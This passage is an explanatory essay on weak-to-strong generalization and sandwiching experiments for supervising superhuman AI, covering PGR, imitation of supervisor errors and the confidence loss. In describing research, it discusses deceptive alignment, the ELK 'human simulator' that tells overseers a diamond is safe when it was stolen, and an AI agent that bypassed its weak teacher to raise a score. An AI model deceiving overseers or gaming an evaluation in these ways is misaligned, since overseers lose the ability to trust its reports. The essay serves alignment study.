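# Disanalogies that weak-to-strong generalization and sandwiching experiments acknowledge, and what later work showed about them

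## The two experiments and the problem they stand in for

Weak-to-strong generalization and sandwiching are experimental designs from AI safety research that try to study, with present-day models, how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small language model provides the training labels for a much larger one. In a sandwiching experiment, people with no expertise in a subject oversee a model that is better at it than they are, and experts then check the result. Neither design reproduces the real situation. The original researchers listed the differences at the time, and later work has tried to find out how much they matter.

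### The supervision problem

Companies train chat assistants largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

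In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No person could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant describes it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. People could still rate the code, but their ratings would contain errors that nobody could find, and it is unclear how a model trained on those ratings would behave in cases the raters could not judge. In its announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI calls people in this position "weak supervisors".

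When these designs appeared, nobody could study the problem directly, because no system yet exceeded human abilities broadly. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) made this point in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, and OpenAI gave the same reason a year later for working with an analogy. Burns and colleagues wrote that earlier research either used theory and toy problems to study the superhuman case or asked people to supervise models whose work they could still check.

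*Trust Functions* (2026) observes that language models now sometimes outperform people on complex tasks, so researchers can no longer assume that human supervision is reliable. Scalable oversight methods help people supervise models that outperform them on the task at hand, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production. The public evidence on these methods therefore comes from experiments, and its value depends largely on how closely the experiments resemble the real problem.

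### How the weak-to-strong experiment works

Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They had reason to hope this could work, because a large model that has learned to write complicated code has probably also learned something about whether code follows an instruction. The supervisor's labels would then only have to bring out a skill the model already has, which researchers call elicitation. But training rewards the large model for matching the labels it receives, including the wrong ones, so it could end up only learning to imitate its supervisor.

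The procedure runs as follows.

1. Take a dataset with known correct answers (the "ground truth") and split it in two. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first part, that is, train it further on this one task. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Run the weak supervisor on the second part and keep its predictions. These are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong.
3. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student. It never trains on the correct answers.
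4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

The experimenters then test the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on new examples and score their answers against the ground truth. If the student scores higher than the supervisor whose labels it learned from, weak-to-strong generalization has occurred.

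The main experiments used only base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been pretrained but not trained further to act as assistants. The models spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. They did not include the models the public knew as GPT-2 or GPT-3, so "GPT-2-level" in the paper refers to a level of ability. All of them shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, so the supervisor and student were much more alike than a person and a language model are.

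Using a model as the supervisor lets researchers run the experiment with any pair of models and on any task that has an answer key. They also get results quickly, because they do not have to recruit anyone.

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the strong student answers 75%, and the strong ceiling is 90%. The student has gained 15 of the 30 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student does only as well as its supervisor, and a negative PGR means that it does worse. A PGR of 1 means that training on the weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones would have.

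PGR can mislead because it is a ratio. A supervisor at 60%, a student at 61% and a ceiling of 62% also give a PGR of 0.5, although a one-point difference in accuracy could easily be noise. A student with a respectable PGR can also still make many mistakes. In the first example, the student gets a quarter of the questions wrong, while the ceiling model gets a tenth wrong.

PGR also cannot be computed without ground truth. Two of its three terms describe models trained on ground truth, and all three need it for scoring. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the conference version of the paper, that correct labels would not be available in the case they ultimately care about, where models solve tasks that people cannot evaluate. A future supervisor therefore could not use PGR to see how the supervision was going. The researchers repeatedly checked their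 student models against ground truth while developing methods, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

Later work still uses the measure. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) applies it in a mathematical analysis of how knowledge passes between models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a project that used it to score the research of AI agents, with a small open-weights model as the student and a smaller one as its teacher.

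### What plain fine-tuning achieved

Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on the weak labels without any refinements. They used three families of tasks, and the results differed greatly between them.

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects. The researchers turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with the two answers about equally common, so guessing scores 50%. The students did well on these tasks, with PGR staying above 20% even when the supervisors were very weak and the students had many orders of magnitude more compute. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

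Burns and colleagues write in their introduction that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it. Later, they give a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor with the largest student, as the baseline for an improved training method (the confidence loss). The two figures may not describe exactly the same comparison, but the lower one is safer to quote for the widest gap in the study.

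In the chess puzzles, the model received the moves that led to a position and had to produce the best next move. The weak label was the move the small model rated most likely. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% with a supervisor not far below the student in size. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend on the language tasks. This is concerning because, in the future case, the student keeps growing while its human supervisors stay roughly as they are.

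The third task was reward modelling on OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT. Given a conversation and two candidate replies, the model had to predict which reply a human labeller had preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. PGR almost never passed 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute.

Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to what developers do when they align an assistant, so its poor result deserves more than a third of the weight. It is also an incomplete test of RLHF, because the researchers measured only the accuracy of the reward models and did not train an assistant with them. They left open why the language tasks went so much better.

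| Task family | What the model predicts | PGR with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Whether an answer or label is correct | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% for some small gaps |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which of two replies a person preferred | About 10%; almost never above 20% |

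In nearly every combination of models, on all three task families, the student outperformed its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) still treats this as a counterintuitive finding that needs a mechanism, since the training objective only rewards fitting the weak model's labels. But most students remained well short of the ceiling, and in 2023 Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. They changed "will likely" to "may" in the conference version.

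### Sandwiching

Sandwiching keeps people as the supervisors. Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed the design from an untested 2021 proposal. It places a model between non-experts and experts on some task. The non-experts understand what the task is but lack knowledge or skill that it requires, so without help they can neither do it reliably nor judge the model's attempts. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but does not reliably use it. The experts can do the task and recognise good work. The non-experts apply some oversight technique, such as questioning the model closely or judging a debate between two copies of it, until they believe its work is reliable. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts take part only afterwards, when they compare the result with what the model achieves under their own careful supervision.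 Bowman and colleagues give the example of people without medical training who try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same roles to software, with users who cannot fully specify what they want or verify what the model builds.

### Who stands in for whom

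Each party in the two designs takes the place of a party in the future case.

| Role | Weak-to-strong experiment | Sandwiching experiment | Future case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A small model, fine-tuned on correct labels | Non-experts | People, the best experts among them |
| Supervised system | A larger pretrained model | A model more capable than the non-experts and less capable than the experts | A system more capable than any person at the task |
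| Check on the result | Ground truth from the dataset | Experts | Nobody |
| Standard of comparison | The large model trained on correct labels | The model under expert supervision | Unknown |

The difficulty is in the last column. Both designs work because someone has the right answers and keeps them from the supervisor. In the future case nobody will have those answers, and a supervisor's mistakes would come to light, if at all, through their consequences.

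Sandwiching experiments test whether a technique can improve the supervision that people give, while weak-to-strong experiments leave the supervision faulty and measure how far the student can surpass it. Burns and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. A developer could in principle use both, first helping people to label better and then relying on the model to generalize correctly despite the remaining errors.

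A disanalogy is a difference between an experiment and the situation it stands in for that may keep the results from carrying over. Most differences are harmless and do not count as disanalogies. For example, a GPT-2-level model knows far less than a person does, but this would not matter if students responded to its labels much as a future system would respond to ours. Burns and colleagues similarly consider a setup analogous if its results do not rest on assumptions that will break down later.

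A difference that matters can change the measurements without being detectable from them. Suppose, in the invented figures, that 5 of the student's 15 points came from some feature of the experiment that will be absent in the future. Without it the student would score 70%, and PGR would be 0.33 instead of 0.5, but the original three scores would not reveal this. Other differences could make the future problem look harder than it is. The two differences that Burns and colleagues named could both, by their own account, make the results look too good. Imitation saliency is how readily a model can represent and copy its supervisor's judgements, including the errors. Pretraining leakage is the presence of human-level performance on the tested task in the pretraining data.

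## What the weak-to-strong authors conceded, and which conclusions it touches

Burns and colleagues describe imitation saliency and pretraining leakage first as limitations of their method, and then in more detail in their discussion. They thought their design avoided a large disanalogy in earlier experiments, where supervisors could still check the models' work, and they expected that researchers would have to keep improving the design. They also say that nobody knows how future models will work, and they list the assumptions behind their wider plan for aligning AI in an appendix.

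### Differences between the experiment and the future case

Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if developers keep pretraining them on human writing. Training such a model on human labels might teach it to answer as a person would, errors included, even where it could do better. The students in the experiment had no comparable preparation for predicting small models. They copied some of their supervisors' errors, but Burns and colleagues suspected that copying was less of a problem for these students than it will be for a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues added that small models' errors may differ in kind from human errors.

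The pretraining data very likely contained questions similar to those in SciQ, one of the language tasks, which consists of simple science questions, along with good human answers. Given such leakage, fine-tuning only has to elicit a kind of performance already present in the pretraining data. A superhuman model may acquire its best abilities without training on demonstrations of them, for instance through reinforcement learning, and such abilities may be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues also conjectured that leakage helps prompting (describing the task to the model in text, without further training) more than it helps fine-tuning.

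"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" acknowledges a smaller leak in one of its methods. Before training students as reward models, the researchers had them learn to generate the replies in the ChatGPT comparison data, with the human preferences removed. Some of those replies could have come from people or stronger models, so the students may have seen examples of strong performance.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also makes the more general point that superhuman models could have different inductive biases, which are the tendencies that lead a model to learn one rule rather than another from the same data. These biases matter here because a student trained on weak labels can learn either to do the task or to predict its supervisor. The paper doesn't specify whether new biases would make generalization from weak labels better or worse than it is today, and either is possible.

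### The assumptions behind the alignment plan

Burns and colleagues did not expect people to supervise arbitrarily intelligent systems directly. Their plan was to align the first model capable of automating alignment research, check it with the best available tests, and then have it do the research needed to align much smarter systems. Weak-to-strong methods would help with aligning that first model. Appendix G.3 of the paper lists six assumptions this plan makes in addition to the two disanalogies:

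- Pretrained base models will be highly intelligent but will not have long-term goals of their own, and so will not be deceptively aligned, that is, behave well in training for the sake of some other goal.
- The concepts that researchers elicit from the model, such as whether a statement is true, will hold up when another model trains against them, or the plan will need only a little such training.
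- The future model will have some concept, such as honesty, that is natural enough to elicit and that people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands.
- Progress will be gradual enough that researchers can use somewhat superhuman models to finish the work before much more powerful ones arrive.
- Moderately superhuman models will be able to solve alignment, so that weak-to-strong methods only have to bridge a limited gap, of perhaps four orders of magnitude of effective compute.
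- Researchers can align the first model well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values.

The paper describes the list as incomplete and does not treat these assumptions as valid by default. Most of them have little to do with how accurately a student answers test questions. Even if a new method reached a PGR of 1 on every task in the study, researchers would still not know whether a future base model had goals of its own, or how quickly more powerful models would follow it.

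### The research practice they recommended

In Appendix F of the paper, Burns and colleagues discuss how to study a problem that has not arisen yet. They recommend making experiments progressively more like the future problem and recording the differences that remain. They also recommend listing the assumptions behind the results and varying them to see whether the results change. A finding that holds under many different assumptions is more likely to hold under unknown future conditions. As new kinds of models appear, researchers should revise the experiments and recheck old findings.

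The appendix also advises against techniques that are likely to stop working with superhuman models, such as prompting. A prompt encourages a model to continue the text as a person plausibly would, whereas fine-tuning can, at least intuitively, encourage it to output its knowledge regardless of how it acquired it. The appendix suggests looking for practical benefits today, such as aligning GPT-4 to follow instructions with only GPT-3-level supervision, but warns that alignment research often goes wrong by prioritizing present usefulness over resemblance to the future problem.

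Some of the follow-up work that Burns and colleagues request would improve the experiment by removing the two disanalogies, moving from classification to complicated generative tasks, or looking for differences that nobody had listed. Other work would measure how much the existing differences matter. For example, they suggest having third graders supervise the strongest current models and checking whether the results are broadly similar to those with small models as supervisors. If they were, the difference between a person and a small model would be less worrying, even though it remained. They also ask others to test the conjecture about prompting and to find out whether a reward model with a high PGR stays accurate when a developer trains an assistant against it.

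### Five kinds of conclusion

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that scientists should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. When they can only test it in a different situation, they have to allow for the differences. For example, if a simulation of how radioactive material spreads does well over simple terrain, that is only weak support for using it near a reactor in complex terrain. The weak-to-strong experiment is a model in this sense, and people have used it to support at least five kinds of conclusion.

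The most modest conclusion is that a student can exceed its supervisor at all. This claim is about existing models, and later work supports it. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, found the effect across 21 language datasets using two open models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. The students did exceed their supervisors, though leakage may be part of the reason. The disanalogies become a problem when someone extends the claim to people supervising superhuman models.

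A second conclusion is that plain fine-tuning on human labels will not be enough for superhuman systems. This is a forecast, so every difference between the experiment and the future case affects how well the experiment supports it.

Researchers also use the experiment to rank methods. One method, the confidence loss, rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. A researcher who prefers it to plain fine-tuning on this evidence has to assume that it would still do better in the future, but not that it would still score 80%.

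The conceded disanalogies cast more doubt on explanations of the effect. A student may beat its supervisor because it can already do the task and the weak labels merely elicit that ability, or because large models have trouble reproducing the errors of small ones. Both explanations may be partly true. In a future model that can easily copy its supervisor, the advantage should largely remain if it came from existing ability, but shrink if it came from difficulty in copying. Researchers cannot tell from a high PGR alone which of these to expect.

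The most ambitious conclusion is that a method will work on superhuman systems. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not claim this for any of them. Establishing it would require addressing the two disanalogies, possible new inductive biases, and whichever of the six assumptions the intended use relies on.

### Reasoning from the direction of bias

If both named disanalogies make students look better than they will be, the measured PGR is an upper limit on the future PGR. A low score would then be evidence that the future PGR will also be low, but a high score would leave open whether it will be high or low.

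The PGR on reward modelling was about 10%. If the experiment could err equally in either direction, the future figure might be 5% or 15%. If it can only overstate the PGR, the future figure is 10% or less, which strengthens the case against relying on plain fine-tuning. The confidence loss scored nearly 80%, but if that is an overestimate, the future figure could be 70%, 30% or zero, because nobody knows the size of the error. An experiment that errs upwards is therefore much better evidence that a method will fail than that it will work.

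I think of this as the best reason to take the paper's pessimistic finding more seriously than its optimistic ones.

However, the argument applies only to the method that produced the low score. Burns and colleagues raised PGR on reward modelling by about 10–20% by first training students to generate the replies in the comparison data. Also stopping training at the best point brought PGR to about 30–40%, but they needed ground truth to find that point, which a future supervisor would not have.

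The argument also depends on knowing the direction of the overall bias, which the two named disanalogies do not settle. New inductive biases could raise or lower the scores, and so could the difference between human errors and those of small models, because student models learn well despite errors that look random to them but poorly when the errors are easy to predict. The size of the gap may make some results too pessimistic. The experiments spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, while the alignment plan is based on a gap of perhaps four. The widest gaps in chess, where PGR was near zero for the smallest supervisors, may therefore be harder than any the plan requires. If some differences inflate a score and others depress it, researchers need to know the size of each effect as well as its direction to work out the overall bias.

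### When the ceiling moves

Another difficulty is that PGR is a ratio, so a disanalogy can inflate the student's accuracy without inflating its PGR if it also raises the ceiling. Leakage could plausibly raise both, since a large model that has seen a task in pretraining may also do better when trained on correct labels.

The invented scores used earlier were 60% for the supervisor, 75% for the student and 90% for the ceiling. If removing the leakage lowers the student's score by 5 points, the effect on PGR depends on how the other two scores change.

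| Effect of removing the leakage | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original scores) | 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Only the student loses 5 points | 60% | 70% | 90% | 0.33 |
| The ceiling also loses 10 points | 60% | 70% | 80% | 0.50 |
| The ceiling also loses 15 points | 60% | 70% | 75% | 0.67 |
| All three lose 5 points | 55% | 70% | 85% | 0.50 |

The student is equally accurate in the last four rows, yet its PGR ranges from 0.33 to 0.67. If the supervisor's score stays fixed and the ceiling stays above it, PGR falls only if the ratio of the student's drop in score to the ceiling's drop is greater than the original PGR. The student's score therefore has to drop more than half as much as the ceiling's if the original PGR is 0.5, but only more than a tenth as much if it is 0.1.

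This supports the pessimistic argument, because when leakage has helped both the student and the ceiling, a low PGR is more likely than a high one to be an overestimate. Imitation saliency is less of a problem here because the ceiling model trains on correct labels and has no weak supervisor to copy. A greater ability to copy should therefore lower the student's score and leave the ceiling roughly unchanged.

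The ceiling did rise in one of the real experiments. Learning to generate the replies improved both the students and the models trained on correct preferences, so Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same extra step before calculating PGR. PGR still rose by about 10–20% after this adjustment.

A tiny gap between supervisor and ceiling can also produce absurd PGR values. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on weak preference labels and reported one PGR of 1537.5% and another of −1315.4%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid where the supervisor outperforms the ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) relies on test accuracy because it found differences in PGR between weak models not very informative. Publishing the three underlying scores alongside PGR would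 let readers see whether a change came from the student or from the ceiling.

### Why a ranking of methods can fail

Inflation distorts a comparison between methods unless it raises their scores by about the same amount. Suppose method A has a PGR of 0.60 and method B has 0.50, and that the experiment inflates A's score by 0.30 and B's by 0.05. Without the inflation, A would score 0.30 and B 0.45, so B would rank higher.

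Leakage of task demonstrations into the pretraining data may affect how prompting compares with fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues found that prompting the largest student models with a few weakly labelled examples matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels. If leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, as they conjectured, prompting could do worse than fine-tuning on tasks that nobody has demonstrated in the pretraining data.

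In the original study, the ranking of methods already changed with the task and with the size of the gap between supervisor and student, so it could easily change again with a new kind of supervisor or student. The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students and much better when the gap was large. Bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one and so on up to the largest, helped in chess but brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

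The choice of test data can also change whether a method appears to work. Le and colleagues trained students on one preference dataset and tested them on both that dataset and others. When they trained Llama models on HelpSteer3 with a method called SEAM, the student scored 15.67 percentage points below its supervisor on HelpSteer3, but 9.95 and 6.25 points above it on two other helpfulness datasets.

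Searching for the highest score makes the problem worse, because the winning method may be the one that best exploits a peculiarity of the experiment. Anthropic set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong methods, and they reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat preference dataset. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which reached 0.23. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents' best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code. One agent also noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and used this to bypass the weak teacher.

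## Whether strong models will copy their supervisors' errors

A model trained on a person's labels can fit them by doing the task correctly or by predicting what that person would say. Both approaches match the labels where the person is right, but training favours the second because it also matches the person's mistakes.

Suppose reviewers label code as safe or unsafe and regularly overlook one kind of vulnerability. A model that learned the task would flag the vulnerability, but one that learned to predict the reviewers would call the code safe, even if it could recognise the problem. This is the concern behind imitation saliency, since a superhuman model may be able to predict its supervisor much more easily than the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments could.

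### The human simulator

This worry is older than the weak-to-strong experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. An AI system operates the actuators. It uses a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next from earlier footage and a planned series of actions. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage looks good to them.

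Some plans may be too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage still looks fine. To predict what the camera would show afterwards, the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train an addition to the predictor, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple situations, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones.

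This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. In the simple situations, people's conclusions are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and fit the training data equally well. When a plan makes the footage misleading, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

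Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside, but they note that a mistake would favour the human simulator over the direct translator, because only the simulator reproduces the wrong label. Weak-to-strong experiments have this disadvantage from the start, because their weak labels always include some errors.

The human simulator is also hard to exclude by adjusting the training objective. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. A reporter could satisfy this by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world that fits the footage, then answering as if that world were real. Its answers would vary but still contain only what a person watching the footage might believe.

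Arguments of this kind involve searching for a single plausible case in which a training method fails, without estimating how often real models would become human simulators.

### How much the students copied

A student that perfectly fitted unlimited weak labels would reproduce its supervisor's answers, including the errors, so PGR would be zero. The students in the experiment trained on limited data for at most a few epochs (passes through the data). Burns and colleagues checked for copying by tracking each student's accuracy during training and comparing its answers with the supervisor's.

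In reward modelling, accuracy typically rose throughout training when supervisor and student were close in size. When the size gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. These students had not yet seen any example twice, so the fall was probably not ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises particular training examples. They appear to have been learning regularities in their supervisors' errors.

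Stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling. On the language tasks, it would have raised PGR by 15 points compared with the end of training, and by 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. These figures cover only the copying that starts late in training, and noise may inflate them slightly.

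Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test examples on which the two models give the same answer. With plain fine-tuning, it was high on all three task families and at all model sizes, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student can agree with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right only by copying some of its errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and its student agrees with it on 67%, at least 7 points of agreement must come from shared mistakes, even if the student accepts every correct label.

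The real amount of copying may be larger. A student that accepts 85% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones also agrees with its supervisor on 67% of the questions (51 points from correct labels and 16 from wrong ones). It corrects the remaining errors, which make up 24% of the questions, so its accuracy is 75%, compared with the supervisor's 60%. A student can therefore copy many of its supervisor's errors and still be considerably more accurate.

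Burns and colleagues were then surprised to find that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although all of them were trained to match the supervisors' labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. The drop in agreement was especially strong on examples where the supervisor was wrong, but overall agreement also fell with student size in chess and reward modelling.

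Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. They cite earlier research on knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. That research found that the learning model matches the other surprisingly badly, even when it has the capacity to do better.

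This trend does not necessarily extend to human supervisors. In the GPT-4 family, larger students were better at the tasks but apparently did not improve as much at predicting a small model. A larger model pretrained on human writing will probably be better at both the tasks and predicting people, so the trend could go either way.

Some countermeasures may also have shown no benefit because the students had difficulty copying their supervisors. Burns and colleagues tried several techniques that limit how much fine-tuning can change a model, including stronger weight decay, dropout and low-rank adaptation, and found no significant improvement. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students reproduce their supervisors less well, especially early in training, but did not make them more accurate in the end. Burns and colleagues note that such techniques could matter more for a student that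 fits the weak labels well.

### The confidence loss

The method that did reduce copying was the confidence loss. In plain fine-tuning, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) depends only on how far the student's prediction is from the weak label. The confidence loss adds a term for how far the prediction is from a rounded version of itself:

L(f) = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

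Here f(x) is the probability that the student assigns to "yes" on example x, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability. f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the student assigns little probability to the target answer. α is the weight on the student's own prediction, and α = 0 gives plain fine-tuning.

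The formula is equivalent to training the student on a mixed target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the student gives it 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5, so the student's prediction rounds to 0. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student up from 0.2 towards 0.7, whereas the confidence loss pulls it down slightly, towards 0.175.

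Burns and colleagues started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learned from the weak labels first and gave more weight to its own predictions later. They also reset the threshold for every batch so that exactly half the examples counted as "yes", which suited their balanced datasets. This made little difference for most combinations of models and data but a significant difference for a few. Resetting the threshold this way is practical only when there are few possible answers, so the method does not transfer directly to writing code or prose.

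The method's large gains in PGR on the language tasks came with lower agreement between student and supervisor, mainly because students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a few cases, students agreed with the ground truth more often than with their supervisors. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the benefit of stopping training at the ideal point, rather than at the point chosen using weak labels, also shrank from about 15 points of PGR to about 5. These results fit the idea that the method works by discouraging imitation.

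But the loss doesn't depend on the true answers, so it reinforces the student's wrong predictions as readily as its right ones. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so favoring the student helps only if it is right in most of the disagreements. This may explain why the method helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was large, and slightly hurt smaller students. It also suggests that the loss would reinforce copying in a student that has become good at simulating its supervisor, because such a student would seldom disagree with the weak labels and its confident predictions would be the supervisor's answers.

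### Two tests that make copying easy

Burns and colleagues conjectured that if two strong models were equally good at a task, the one much better at imitating the supervisor would generalize worse. They tested this in two artificial settings.

One test used linear probes, which are classifiers that decide from a weighted sum of a model's internal features. The researchers took the features that a medium-sized GPT-4-family model computed for the SciQ science questions. The weak supervisors were probes that used only the first part of the feature list, and the students used more of it. A student could copy its supervisor exactly by giving the extra features a weight of zero. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000 for the students.

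The students were not substantially more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were correct. Agreement stayed below 100%, probably because the data was finite and the training slightly penalized large weights. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' errors with the same number of random ones, students became substantially more accurate than their labels.

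They also took labels from a probe with 300 features and added random errors to them. A student trained on these labels with all the features came close to the probe's own accuracy, but not to the accuracy it could have reached with correct labels. It had filtered out the random errors but kept the probe's systematic ones.

The other test used language models. The researchers added a sentence stating the supervisor's label ("correct" or "incorrect") to every prompt, then asked the student for its own label. The student could imitate the supervisor just by repeating a word from the prompt.

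| Training method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The students had the same pretraining as before and presumably knew as much about the tasks, yet nearly all of the gain disappeared. So a student's existing ability is not enough to produce weak-to-strong generalization. Copying the supervisor must also be hard enough that the student does not learn to do it. The confidence loss, which was meant to prevent copying, was the strongest method on these tasks but did little better on average. It did achieve some generalization on several tasks, and the wide margin around its average suggests that results varied a lot.

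The prompt test is an extreme case because it puts the supervisor's answer next to every question. A future model will have to predict what a person would say, and it will sometimes be wrong because people disagree and make careless mistakes. Copying in the test also took much less work than answering the question, which may not be true for a model that finds the question easy. The linear probes are also an extreme case, because the student contains an exact copy of its supervisor.

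Results for real superhuman models probably lie somewhere between these tests and the main experiments, so the importance of imitation saliency depends on how quickly PGR falls as copying becomes easier. It is a modest disanalogy if PGR stays high until imitation is almost effortless, but if PGR falls sharply once predicting the supervisor is about as easy as doing the task, most of the paper's optimistic results depend on this disanalogy. Researchers could test intermediate cases by putting the weak label in only some prompts or by making the stated label unreliable.

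A model that copies its supervisor's errors may still retain what it knew. In the ordinary experiment, without labels in the prompts, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on weak labels and then trained linear probes on their internal features using correct labels. Fine-tuning on the weak labels had made the correct answers easier to recover from those features. The probes averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for probes on models without the fine-tuning and 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels.

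*Eliciting latent knowledge* inspired research such as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023), which looks for patterns in a model's activations that indicate the truth even when its output is false. A probe for such patterns could in principle recover knowledge that a human simulator leaves out of its answers. But Burns and colleagues' probes needed correct labels, which a future supervisor would have only for questions that people can answer reliably.

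### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

If copying removes the gain, then disagreeing with the supervisor might be a sign of progress. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for tasks where the model predicts a number:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student's and supervisor's errors are each the average squared difference between their predictions and the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. The student's error is therefore lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

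In a small invented example, the inputs −1 and 1 are equally common and the true rule is to multiply by 2, so the correct outputs are −2 and 2. The supervisor multiplies by 3 and adds 2, which gives −1 and 5. Its mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The student can only multiply its input by some number and cannot add a constant. The multiplier that best fits the weak labels is 3, so the student predicts −3 and 3. Its error is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and its misfit to the weak labels is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The student's error is therefore lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit.

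The student copied the wrong multiplier but not the added constant, because it could represent only the first mistake. If the student can also add a constant, it fits the weak labels perfectly, with zero misfit, and its error rises to 5. The more flexible student does worse with the same supervisor, as the linear probes did when they could reproduce their supervisors' errors.

The inequality depends on four conditions:

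- The measure of error is the squared difference.
- The student chooses from a convex set of functions, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set also belongs to it. This holds if the student keeps its pretrained features fixed and learns only a linear function of them.
- The student finds the function in this set that fits the weak labels best over the whole distribution of inputs.
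- The true function is in the set.

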